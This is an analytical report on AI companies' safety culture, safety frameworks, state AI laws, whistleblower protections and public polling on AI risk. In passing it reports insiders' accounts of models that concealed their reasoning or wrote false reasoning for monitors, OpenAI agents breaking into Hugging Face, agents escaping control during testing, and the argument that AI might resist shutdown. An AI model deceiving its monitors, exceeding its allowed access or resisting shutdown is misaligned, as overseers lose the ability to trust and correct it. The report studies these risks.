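On 24 November 2026 Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in tests, and that sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought researchers could solve these problems, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several employees thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were, and researchers feared the executives would put profit first.

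Two dozen anonymous sources can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. Better evidence of the numbers is a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier developers, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. That is a lot of people to take a public position that might embarrass their employers, but they are still a minority in an industry where Anthropic alone employs over 5,000.

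Anthropic's spokesperson responded to the concerns that Mills reported by saying, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage.

The alarm can be read as proof that the safety culture is alive. James Reason's informed culture depends on staff who report bad news and managers who don't punish them for it. Hubinger said publicly that Anthropic had no plan for its central problem, and more than two months later he was still in his post. SaferAI had given Anthropic 90% for its commitments on speaking up, which include anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation, so in this case the company's behaviour matched its written commitments.

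The heads of AI companies know about their researchers' fears, unlike the officials who approved Challenger's launch, and have repeated some of those fears in public. After Hubinger's post, Dario Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down.

The other reading is that the culture no longer guides the company's decisions. If Marks is right that the most senior people worry most, the companies are going ahead even though their leaders know the danger. Coxon likewise describes people at Anthropic who understand the risk and continue anyway. An informed culture also needs managers who act on bad news, and some of the people who spoke to Mills may have done so because they doubted their own managers would. When worried researchers resign, a company loses the people who maintain its culture, and those who remain may find it easier to go along with the race.

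Both readings can be true, because the first is about what staff believe and say, and the second is about how much power they have. The companies' decisions suggest that this power is greatest shortly before a release. OpenAI delayed one model and shelved another, and Anthropic kept Model 2 from the public, although it gave no safety reason. The evidence of restraint in training and internal use is weaker. Both companies took steps to pause training while they investigated the summer's incidents, according to Nolan, and Anthropic delayed pre-training for one model. But OpenAI was training a much more powerful model by the end of August, and Anthropic's staff kept using Model 2. If the most dangerous models increasingly go unreleased, a culture that mainly restrains releases will protect people less.

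Since 2021, open concern among staff and the procedures for handling it have both grown, but the companies' promises to stop have weakened. Between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta each made some kind of pledge to pause, and by June 2026 all four had weakened or abandoned it, according to the Future of Life Institute. If such pledges had a ten-year half-life, only about 19% would have disappeared after three years.

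Four pledges are too few to estimate a half-life reliably, especially since all four were under pressure from the same competition and each company could justify its actions by pointing to the others. Pledges to pause may also fade faster than other parts of a safety culture, because a company would give up far more by keeping one than by letting its researchers speak.

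## How expectations spread across the AI profession

AI companies watch their rivals. This made it easier for them to weaken their pledges to pause, but it can also spread caution from one company to the next.

### How norms begin and end

In 1998 the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink divided the life of an international norm into three stages. In the first, people who care strongly about a practice persuade a few governments to adopt it. In the second, the cascade, other governments follow, largely because they want to look respectable. In the third, people have internalised the norm and follow it without much thought.

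Finnemore and Sikkink thought a norm usually starts to cascade once about a third of all states have adopted it, including those without which it would be pointless. About 60 countries backed a ban on landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 signed a treaty banning them that December. In AI, a norm that dozens of small companies followed would achieve little if OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ignored it.

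Professions help with the last stage, because training teaches people what to value as well as how to do the work. Staff who change jobs carry norms with them, and people who turn down a job can also spread them. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits at Anthropic to tell the companies they rejected which responsible practice had swayed them. Amodei writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive, however, and the strategy flatters the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may praise a practice just to seem a good fit, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

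Diana Panke and Ulrich Petersohn argued in 2012 that a norm starts to break down when someone violates it openly and goes unpunished. Others conclude that they can violate it too, and people abandon the norm in a cascade, much as they adopted it.

In the 1930s the main naval powers agreed that submarines would not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. Germany abandoned the rule early in the Second World War, and the United States dropped it within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Yet the same countries largely kept to the ban on using chemical weapons against each other. Jeffrey Legro compared these cases in 1997 and found that a military's culture predicted its behaviour better than how clear, old or widely accepted the norm was. Navies that had long thought of submarines as a weapon against trade used them that way. If AI companies are similar, those with the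 weakest safety cultures will be the least likely to follow an industry-wide norm.

### Safety frameworks, from one company to state law

The frontier safety framework is the AI norm with the best-documented history. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to publish their own frameworks, and four more joined later.

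By December 2025, 12 of the 20 companies that had agreed to publish a frontier AI safety framework had done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The 12 included all the leading American developers. The other eight, including IBM, Samsung and the French company Mistral, were ten months past the deadline they had accepted.

| What the framework includes | Companies, out of 12 |
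|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of released models | 12 |
| Some form of internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Protection against theft of the model | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed not to underestimate the model | 7 |

Companies were more willing to copy general promises of oversight than promises that might force them to stop. METR's count also doesn't measure how firm each promise is. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI found a median score of 18%, but calculated that a company could reach 54% by adopting the best wording that any of the 12 had published. Having a framework had therefore become much more common than matching the best published ones.

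Legislators then made this practice a legal requirement. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to write, publish and follow a framework. New York's RAISE Act will impose a similar requirement from 1 January 2027 on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and will give them 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

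Safety frameworks went from one company's policy to a legal duty in little more than two years, far faster than the nuclear and airline industries formalised their safety habits. A norm can evidently build up quickly when it only requires publishing a document, but getting thousands of engineers to change how they work is a much larger task.

### How well companies keep voluntary promises

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments on AI to the White House. In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored how well each company's public behaviour matched these commitments. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. On protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

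The researchers could give credit only for what companies had disclosed. Companies may have good reasons to keep their security measures secret, so some of those that scored zero probably had measures in place. But people relying on the promise can't easily tell whether a measure is missing or just can't be verified.

Companies may also join a scheme mainly to shield themselves from criticism. After the Bhopal disaster, American chemical manufacturers set up a voluntary programme called Responsible Care. In 2000, Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that in the programme's first years, members had improved their environmental record more slowly than non-members. The programme had no real penalties at the time, whereas INPO inspected its members and ranked them in front of their peers.

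AI companies have kept making promises of this kind. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering making the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it stays voluntary, the record of earlier commitments suggests that companies will keep it unevenly, and best where outsiders can see the result.

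### Safety reports that came late

Publishing a safety report on the day of a model's release used to be a fairly strong norm. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed model cards in a 2019 paper. OpenAI published a long report on GPT-4's risks the day it released the model in March 2023. The White House commitments that July included publishing such reports for significant new models.

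In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, explaining that the release was experimental. It published one about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying the model wasn't at the frontier. xAI released Grok 4 in July, also without a model card. If a company can decide for itself that a release is experimental or not at the frontier, it can also decide when the norm of publishing safety documentation applies, even if each explanation sounds reasonable by itself, as Google's and OpenAI's did.

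Critics objected, including sixty British parliamentarians who accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, but the company lost little as a result. Other kinds of disclosure also declined. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which academics use to grade developers on 100 indicators, fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025. The researchers changed the indicators between the two years, so the true decline may be smaller.

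California's SB 53 then stopped part of this erosion by requiring developers to publish a report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, so a three-week delay could now break the law. For models that a company uses only internally, the largest developers must send summaries of their risk assessments to a state office, but the public doesn't get a report.

A newer practice might fill the gap. Anthropic announced in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. It also published figures on how much of its research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides its computing power.

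When METR reviewed Anthropic in November 2026, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But METR had the right to disclose the redactions and could freely publish its main conclusions about risk. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly how much of the evidence they are missing, which is more than they can learn from a company's own report.

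### What AI researchers expect of one another

A professional norm depends on people who believe in it and know what it requires. In Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the oldest arguments for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous. It holds that an AI system with almost any goal would have reason to gain resources and avoid being switched off.

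The least concerned experts in Field's survey were also the least familiar with the arguments about AI risk. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them. The sample was small, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the survey suggests that many researchers accept a general duty without having studied the danger it refers to. These researchers would find it hard to judge whether their employer's precautions were adequate.

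The Pew Research Center surveyed about 1,000 American AI experts for a 2025 report. In the survey, 56% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 55% of the experts had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, almost the same share as among the public. This distrust makes a norm of restraint harder to establish, because people are less willing to hold back if they expect others not to.

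Open letters can show researchers how many of their peers agree. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, gave this as a reason for signing the July 2026 letter on slowing automated AI development. He wrote on the letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), that it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta AI also signed. The signatories asked the US government to support the development of tools for slowing down, but didn't promise to slow down themselves.

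### The right to warn

Speaking up had been riskier two years earlier. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign. OpenAI apologised and dropped the practice.

That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. Six signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, while many of the dangers that worried them were legal. They wanted companies to stop banning criticism, support a culture of open criticism, give staff an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and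 not retaliate against staff who went public after other channels had failed.

SB 53 turned part of this into law about 15 months later. It bars developers from punishing covered employees who report a substantial danger of catastrophe, even if the company has broken no other law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who notices a problem while doing other work may have to rely on older laws.

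Companies moved more slowly when action was voluntary. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI, of the seven companies in its index, had published its full whistleblowing policy. Speaking up seems to have become more normal. In 2024 OpenAI's current staff withheld their names, while in 2026 researchers criticised their own employers by name and stayed in their jobs. But the most prominent of these critics were senior, and a junior employee might still take a considerable risk by speaking up.

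### A profession that grew and then shrank

Social media companies built a safety profession before AI companies did. "Trust and safety" staff write and enforce the rules against fraud, child abuse, incitement and other harms. The field grew quickly after the 2016 US election, when Russian interference on social media became a scandal. Facebook had about 10,000 people working on safety and security in 2017 and about 40,000 by 2021, including contractors. The field got a professional association in 2020 and a conference in 2022.

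Companies were slow to work together even under public pressure. In *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash*, Vykhrest (2025) writes that they had no formal way to share information about threats until they set up a joint forum against terrorism, years after Islamic State had begun posting on their sites.

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now called X, in October 2022. Australia's online safety regulator later found that within about seven months the company had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% and its trust and safety engineers by 80%. The company also took longer to respond to reports of hateful posts. Other companies made cuts too, and in January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on speech.

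The profession had trained people, shared methods and an association, but these gave it no power over an owner who wanted fewer staff. In an extreme case, X lost 80% of its safety engineers in seven months, which implies a half-life of about three months. But dismissed specialists can take their skills elsewhere, and Vykhrest wants AI companies to use those skills.

The law still required some of what companies no longer chose to do. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million for breaking EU rules on transparency and misleading design, partly because it hadn't given researchers proper access to data. But the fine didn't lead X to rehire the people it had dismissed.

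### OpenAI, Anthropic and a shared limit

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably, but Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), questioned whether the industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it wanted to slow.

The next proposal came from OpenAI. In November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of how well the company's models since GPT-3.5 had predicted text after the first stage of training. Models predict text in tokens, which can be words or parts of words. A model's loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. Its perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 5 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain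 as a choice among five equally likely tokens. Lower figures generally indicate a more capable model.

Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and that each commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, also called for agreed limits, with safeguards before each step up, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

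AI companies guard these figures closely. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledged that publishing them would show competitors more clearly where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was urgent enough to justify it.

Shaya Zarkesh doubted that Anthropic would respond in the same spirit. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in 2024, led a research infrastructure team and left about three months before publishing an open letter, *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), on 26 November. Zarkesh thinks people at Anthropic sincerely believe that the world is safer if Anthropic leads. The letter argues that this belief gives them an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, and so to compromise on safety when caution would let a rival overtake it. The belief also depends on rivals being less trustworthy.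 If OpenAI turned out to be responsible, racing against it would be harder to justify, so people at Anthropic have a motive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI.

According to Zarkesh, Anthropic was at first unsure whether to work on making AI more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and eventually saw pushing it forward as desirable. Such a company would find it hard to accept a pact to slow down, because any agreement leaves some things to judgement and each side has to trust the other to respect its spirit. EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026) quotes Zarkesh as saying that it is hard to lead people by example after alienating them.

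Eight days after the letter, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. This is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Zarkesh's argument. Kaplan and Pachocki had also signed the July letter, so both had publicly agreed on the need for such tools before either company released any data.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) also raises three objections to using loss as a limit. Loss misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and carry out tasks. Under a limit on loss alone, a company could stop the first stage of training just short of the limit and use the computing power it saved for reinforcement learning, which might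 make its model far more dangerous without breaking the rule.

These are good objections, and Zarkesh also calls loss a very rough guide to how much harm a model can do. But Zarkesh had predicted that almost any mechanism would face reasonable arguments against it, and that even Anthropic might struggle to separate those arguments from its commercial interests. OpenAI has interests too, and may prefer a measure on which it expects to do well. A rival's record may also justify a company's distrust, whatever the company's motives. A better test of Zarkesh's argument will be whether the two companies ever accept a limit that hurts one more than the other.

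Shared limits are still at norm emergence, the first stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's model. Two companies have published comparable data, and neither has yet had to stop at a limit.

### What changes when a norm becomes law

A company can quietly drop a safety practice only if it is voluntary. SB 53 also makes it easier to see when a company weakens its safety framework. SaferAI had complained that outsiders couldn't tell sensible revisions from backsliding because companies rarely explained their changes. A large developer in California now has to publish and explain any significant change to its framework within 30 days. Rivals face the same duty, so a company gains less by neglecting it.

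The law leaves each company to write its own framework, and SaferAI found vague phrases such as "as appropriate" in most of these frameworks. The maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than a millionth of Anthropic's stock market value. The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar problem after the United States banned discrimination at work. That ban was vague about what employers had to do, so many of them created policies and offices that showed they were complying, whether or not these changed how managers behaved.

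Broader laws may threaten companies more than AI laws do. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of breaking its own internal policies while assuring the public that its tests were secure. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If the state wins, breaking a safety promise will become more expensive, even if no AI law requires the promise.

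Whether legal duties turn into box-ticking seems to depend on what they require. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly compared diversity programmes at 708 American workplaces over three decades. Training for managers did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management. Programmes that made a particular person or committee responsible for results did much more. AI companies' frameworks mostly lack this kind of responsibility. The median score SaferAI gave them for having a dedicated executive in charge of risk was 0%, and seven of the 12 companies scored zero for internal audits.

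Illinois's audits could provide some of that responsibility, but they don't begin until 2028, and auditors are still developing their methods. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the first level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible, including the one at which auditors could rule out serious deception by the company.

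State laws can also disappear suddenly. In 2025 some federal politicians tried to stop states from regulating AI, without putting any federal law in place. Amodei opposed this and wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. Mowshowitz agrees for frontier AI. If Congress instead passed a weak law that overrode the states, companies could drop practices they had kept only because California, New York or Illinois required them.

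## How public awareness of AI risk has changed since 2022

Legislators have more reason to keep AI laws if their voters are worried about AI. There are many polls on AI, but it is hard to know whether voters have become more worried. A review published by the think tank Brookings drew on 218 studies of opinion on AI from 2014 to 2023, with about 1,800 questions in total. However, most surveys measure opinion at only one point in time, as Our World in Data points out. The best evidence of a trend comes from the few pollsters who have kept asking the same question.

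### A jump in 2023, then a lull

The Pew Research Center asks American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In its latest survey, of 3,488 people in June 2026, 52% said they were more concerned than excited (McClain and Park, 2026, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*).

In April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". Another YouGov (2023) poll asked 1,989 adults the same question that November. Later samples were smaller, with 1,110 people in the late 2024 survey covered by MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* and 1,112 in the June 2025 survey by YouGov (2025).

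Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports a yearly survey, run with Bentley University, on whether AI does more harm than good. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) reports how concerned employed people are that AI may make their jobs obsolete. The table gives percentages of Americans, and "concerned" means they said they were "very" or "somewhat" concerned.

| Pollster | Answer | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
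|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | More concerned than excited | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| YouGov | Concerned that AI will end humanity | – | – | 46 (April), 43 (November) | 36 | 37 (March), 43 (June) | – |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | – | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| Quinnipiac | Concerned about own job | – | – | 24 | – | 21 | 30 |

Almost all of the increase Pew measured came between its December 2022 survey, about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and its 2023 survey, around the start of August. In between, millions of people tried a chatbot for the first time. The Future of Life Institute published an open letter in March calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and in May hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Pew's figures can't separate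 the effects of these events. YouGov's can't either, because its series begins less than two weeks after the March letter.

Pew's figure was 52% in both 2023 and 2026. If concern simply accumulated, three more years of campaigning and news coverage should have pushed it well above that. YouGov's figure fell by ten points in 20 months, which would mean a half-life of a little under five years if the fall had continued at that rate, but it had regained most of the loss by June 2025.

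Pew's overall figure has stayed flat, but the figures for some age groups have changed a lot. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI fell from 59% to 47% among people aged 50 to 64, but rose from 42% to 55% among adults under 30. Concern looks most like a steady rise among adults under 30, since the share was only 29% in 2022.

Worry about jobs probably explains part of that increase. Between 2025 and 2026, the share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of American jobs rose from 62% to 75%. If young people are worried mainly about their own job prospects, campaigns about catastrophe may have contributed little to the increase, and a better job market could reverse it.

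Opinion also moved quickly in the first half of 2025, although no event then was as prominent as ChatGPT's release. According to YouGov, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March and 47% in June. Concern therefore doesn't rise only in sudden jumps. The largest jump on record, however, took less than eight months, and concern rose no further for most of the following two years.

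### The warnings of 2026

In the summer and autumn of 2026, the news included OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and calls from the heads of AI companies to slow down. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight.

Their overall opinion of AI changed much less. According to Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026), 39% said AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% in August and the highest figure since pollsters first asked the question in March. The rise could be chance, because the poll has a margin of error of three points and, if August's was similar, the margin on the difference is about four points.

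Quinnipiac's polls show no increase between March and the end of September in the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The share was 55% in March, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported 53% in September.

Warnings about catastrophe may change what people think about catastrophe without changing what they expect from AI in daily life. The share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. That rise would fit this explanation, but a comparison across three years can't show how much of it came from the news in summer 2026.

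### Outside the United States

The polling company Ipsos has repeatedly asked people in about 30 countries whether products and services that use AI make them nervous. The share who agreed was 39% in the results published in 2022, 52% in 2023 and 50% in 2024. This closely matches Pew's series, with one large increase around the time ChatGPT spread and then very little change. The list of countries varied slightly from year to year, and in poorer countries online surveys tend to reach people who are more urban and better educated than average.

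The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute asked people in Britain what would make them more comfortable with AI. The share who chose laws and regulation rose from 62% in the winter of 2022–23 to 72% in late 2024. Britons were still growing more worried about AI in September 2026, after a week of public warnings about it, according to YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*.

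In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup surveyed, more adults felt positive about AI than negative (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). People in wealthy countries with many daily users tended to fear more for the future, which Gallup called the "Paradox of the Worried West" (Gault, 2026, *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway*).

This matters more if AI arrives late, because China may be in the lead by then and American voters have little influence over a Chinese developer.

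### How wording changes the answer

In September 2026, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival. In June 2025, 43% had told YouGov they were concerned about AI ending the human race. Some of the gap may reflect a real increase over those 15 months, but the questions also differ. People can more easily agree that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it "will cause" extinction.

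The word "concerned" is ambiguous too. Two people who agree that extinction would be terrible but is very unlikely may differ on whether they are "concerned", depending on whether they focus on how bad it would be or how unlikely it is. It is also a mild word. When YouGov (2024) asked people to describe their feelings about AI, 49% said they were concerned and only 22% said scared.

A Politico poll avoided this problem by asking about the size of the risk. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 17% thought it almost certain that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one (The Express Tribune, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity*, 2026). The total is 63%, but "moderate" may mean 5% to one person and 40% to another.

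Naming AI in a survey question may also affect the answer. In a YouGov survey from early 2026, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 43% who had been concerned about AI in June 2025. The figure for technology should be at least as high, because anyone who fears that AI will end the human race should also fear that some technology will. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it suggests that people asked about technology in general don't think of everything that might worry them.

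*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five surveys from 2026 on people's general view of AI. More people were negative than positive in all five, but the size of the gap depends heavily on whether people can choose a middle answer. Only 9% gave the positive answer in the Pew and Gallup surveys, which offer a middle answer, compared with 34% in Quinnipiac's, which doesn't. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by more than five to one in Pew's survey but by only 1.6 to one in Quinnipiac's. People who are mildly hopeful therefore seem more likely to choose a middle answer than people who are mildly worried.

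A pollster can get quite different results in the same year by asking different questions. In February 2026, 40% of Americans said AI would have a negative effect on society over the next 20 years, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Four months later, 52% told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI. Because the questions differed, the 12-point gap does not by itself show a rise in alarm.

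The answers a poll offers also affect how many people seem to want AI development to stop. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing development and continuing it, 48% chose a pause. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. Many who chose Politico's pause would probably have preferred a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, based on a poll the same month, also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), but someone can hold that view without wanting a pause.

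Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit respondents. Roser left out polls that use opt-in panels, which anyone can join, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3%. YouGov uses an opt-in panel, though it selects respondents and weights their answers to match the population. Its trends are more trustworthy than the percentages in any single poll, as long as any bias in the panel stays about the same.

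### Worried when asked

All these polls measure concern. Salience depends on what people bring up unprompted, and the longest-running American test of it is an open-ended question from Gallup (2026): "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" People answer in their own words and can name more than one problem.

In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* poll for September 2026, 30% of respondents named the government or poor leadership, 13% inflation and the cost of living, and 10% immigration. AI doesn't have its own category. The closest, "advancement of computers/technology", got 1%. It had been below 0.5% from May to July, so the summer's news may have had some effect, but it had also reached 1% in April.

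In the same month, 73% of Americans were concerned that AI might threaten human survival, and about 1% named any kind of technology as one of the country's most important problems.

*AI 2027* predicted that only 4% of Americans would name AI in Gallup's poll in 2027, even after AI systems had become skilled hackers. A post by the AI Futures Project on reactions to the scenario gives two reasons. The project expected companies to keep their most frightening capabilities secret, and it thought a problem's score in the poll was hard to raise even when the problem worried many people. Only 1% had named climate change the month before.

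By autumn 2026 companies had disclosed some alarming incidents, but AI still scored about 1% in the poll. It would now have to gain at least three points to reach the forecast. Environmental problems, including climate change, also scored 1% in September after decades of campaigning, so a low score on this question doesn't mean that people ignore a problem.

Gallup's question can also miss some worry about AI. A graduate who blames AI for a failed job search may answer "the economy". Few people with such worries can have named unemployment, because only 1% of respondents did. Other voters may rank AI fourth or fifth, too low to mention but high enough to affect a close decision.

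Surveys of political priorities give similar results. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities before the November elections. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters. Only 6% named AI or data centres, while 93% named inflation and the cost of living. These answers show what staff believe about voters, and they predate the summer's incidents, but staff beliefs matter because politicians rely on their advice.

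Issues that voters rank low can quickly become important to them. In a discussion published by The Argument, a magazine that runs its own polls, one participant feared that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI. Another compared AI to abortion. Polls before 2022 hadn't shown how much Republicans would suffer if the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that protected abortion rights. Voters already had opinions about abortion, and the court's decision made those opinions matter. Widespread but quiet concern about AI might work the same way. If so, it would do little to prevent a first disaster but would have a large effect afterwards, which could help prevent the next.

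### What people think the danger is

The most common fear about AI is job loss. In 2026, 79% of Americans told Gallup that AI would reduce the number of jobs in the next ten years, and 71% told Pew the same about the next 20, up from 64% in 2024. Yet only 30% of workers told Quinnipiac that they were concerned about their own job, so most people seem to expect AI to take other people's jobs.

Among the physical dangers of AI, more people fear misuse than loss of control. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI harming people on its own, but that more worry about misuse. In a June 2025 YouGov poll, 63% were very concerned about misleading video and audio, compared with 16% who were very concerned about the end of the human race.

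A worried public might therefore be satisfied with laws on job losses and faked videos. Those laws could be worthwhile, but they would do little about an AI system that escapes its developers' control.

Very few surveys test what people know about AI. According to Gallup, the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, but people may overrate themselves. In December 2022, Pew tested whether people could identify six everyday uses of AI, such as recommending products based on earlier purchases, and only 30% got all six right. Recognising that a product recommendation uses AI is much easier than explaining why an AI system might resist being switched off. Even among the AI experts in Severin Field's survey, few had heard of instrumental convergence, a main argument for expecting such resistance.

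Still, fear of extinction doesn't seem to come simply from unfamiliarity with AI. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who often used AI tools were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In late 2024, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, compared with 36% overall. Yet in June 2025, 51% of people who used AI at least weekly expected it to be good for society, while 27% expected it to be bad. Using AI may convince people that it is powerful, which would make both great benefits and disasters easier to believe in. Age may also explain some of the difference, since younger people use AI more and may differ from older people in other ways.

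In Politico's poll, about half of Americans thought AI leaders who say the technology could kill humanity genuinely believe it, while 26% thought the leaders were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important.

### A gap between the parties

In August 2023, Democrats and Republicans were about equally concerned about AI. WIOD's *Poll* (2023), a radio station's report on a YouGov survey, says that 75% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. By 2026, the two groups differed on several questions about AI.

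| Question | Date | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity | 2023 | Liberals 42% | Conservatives 45% |
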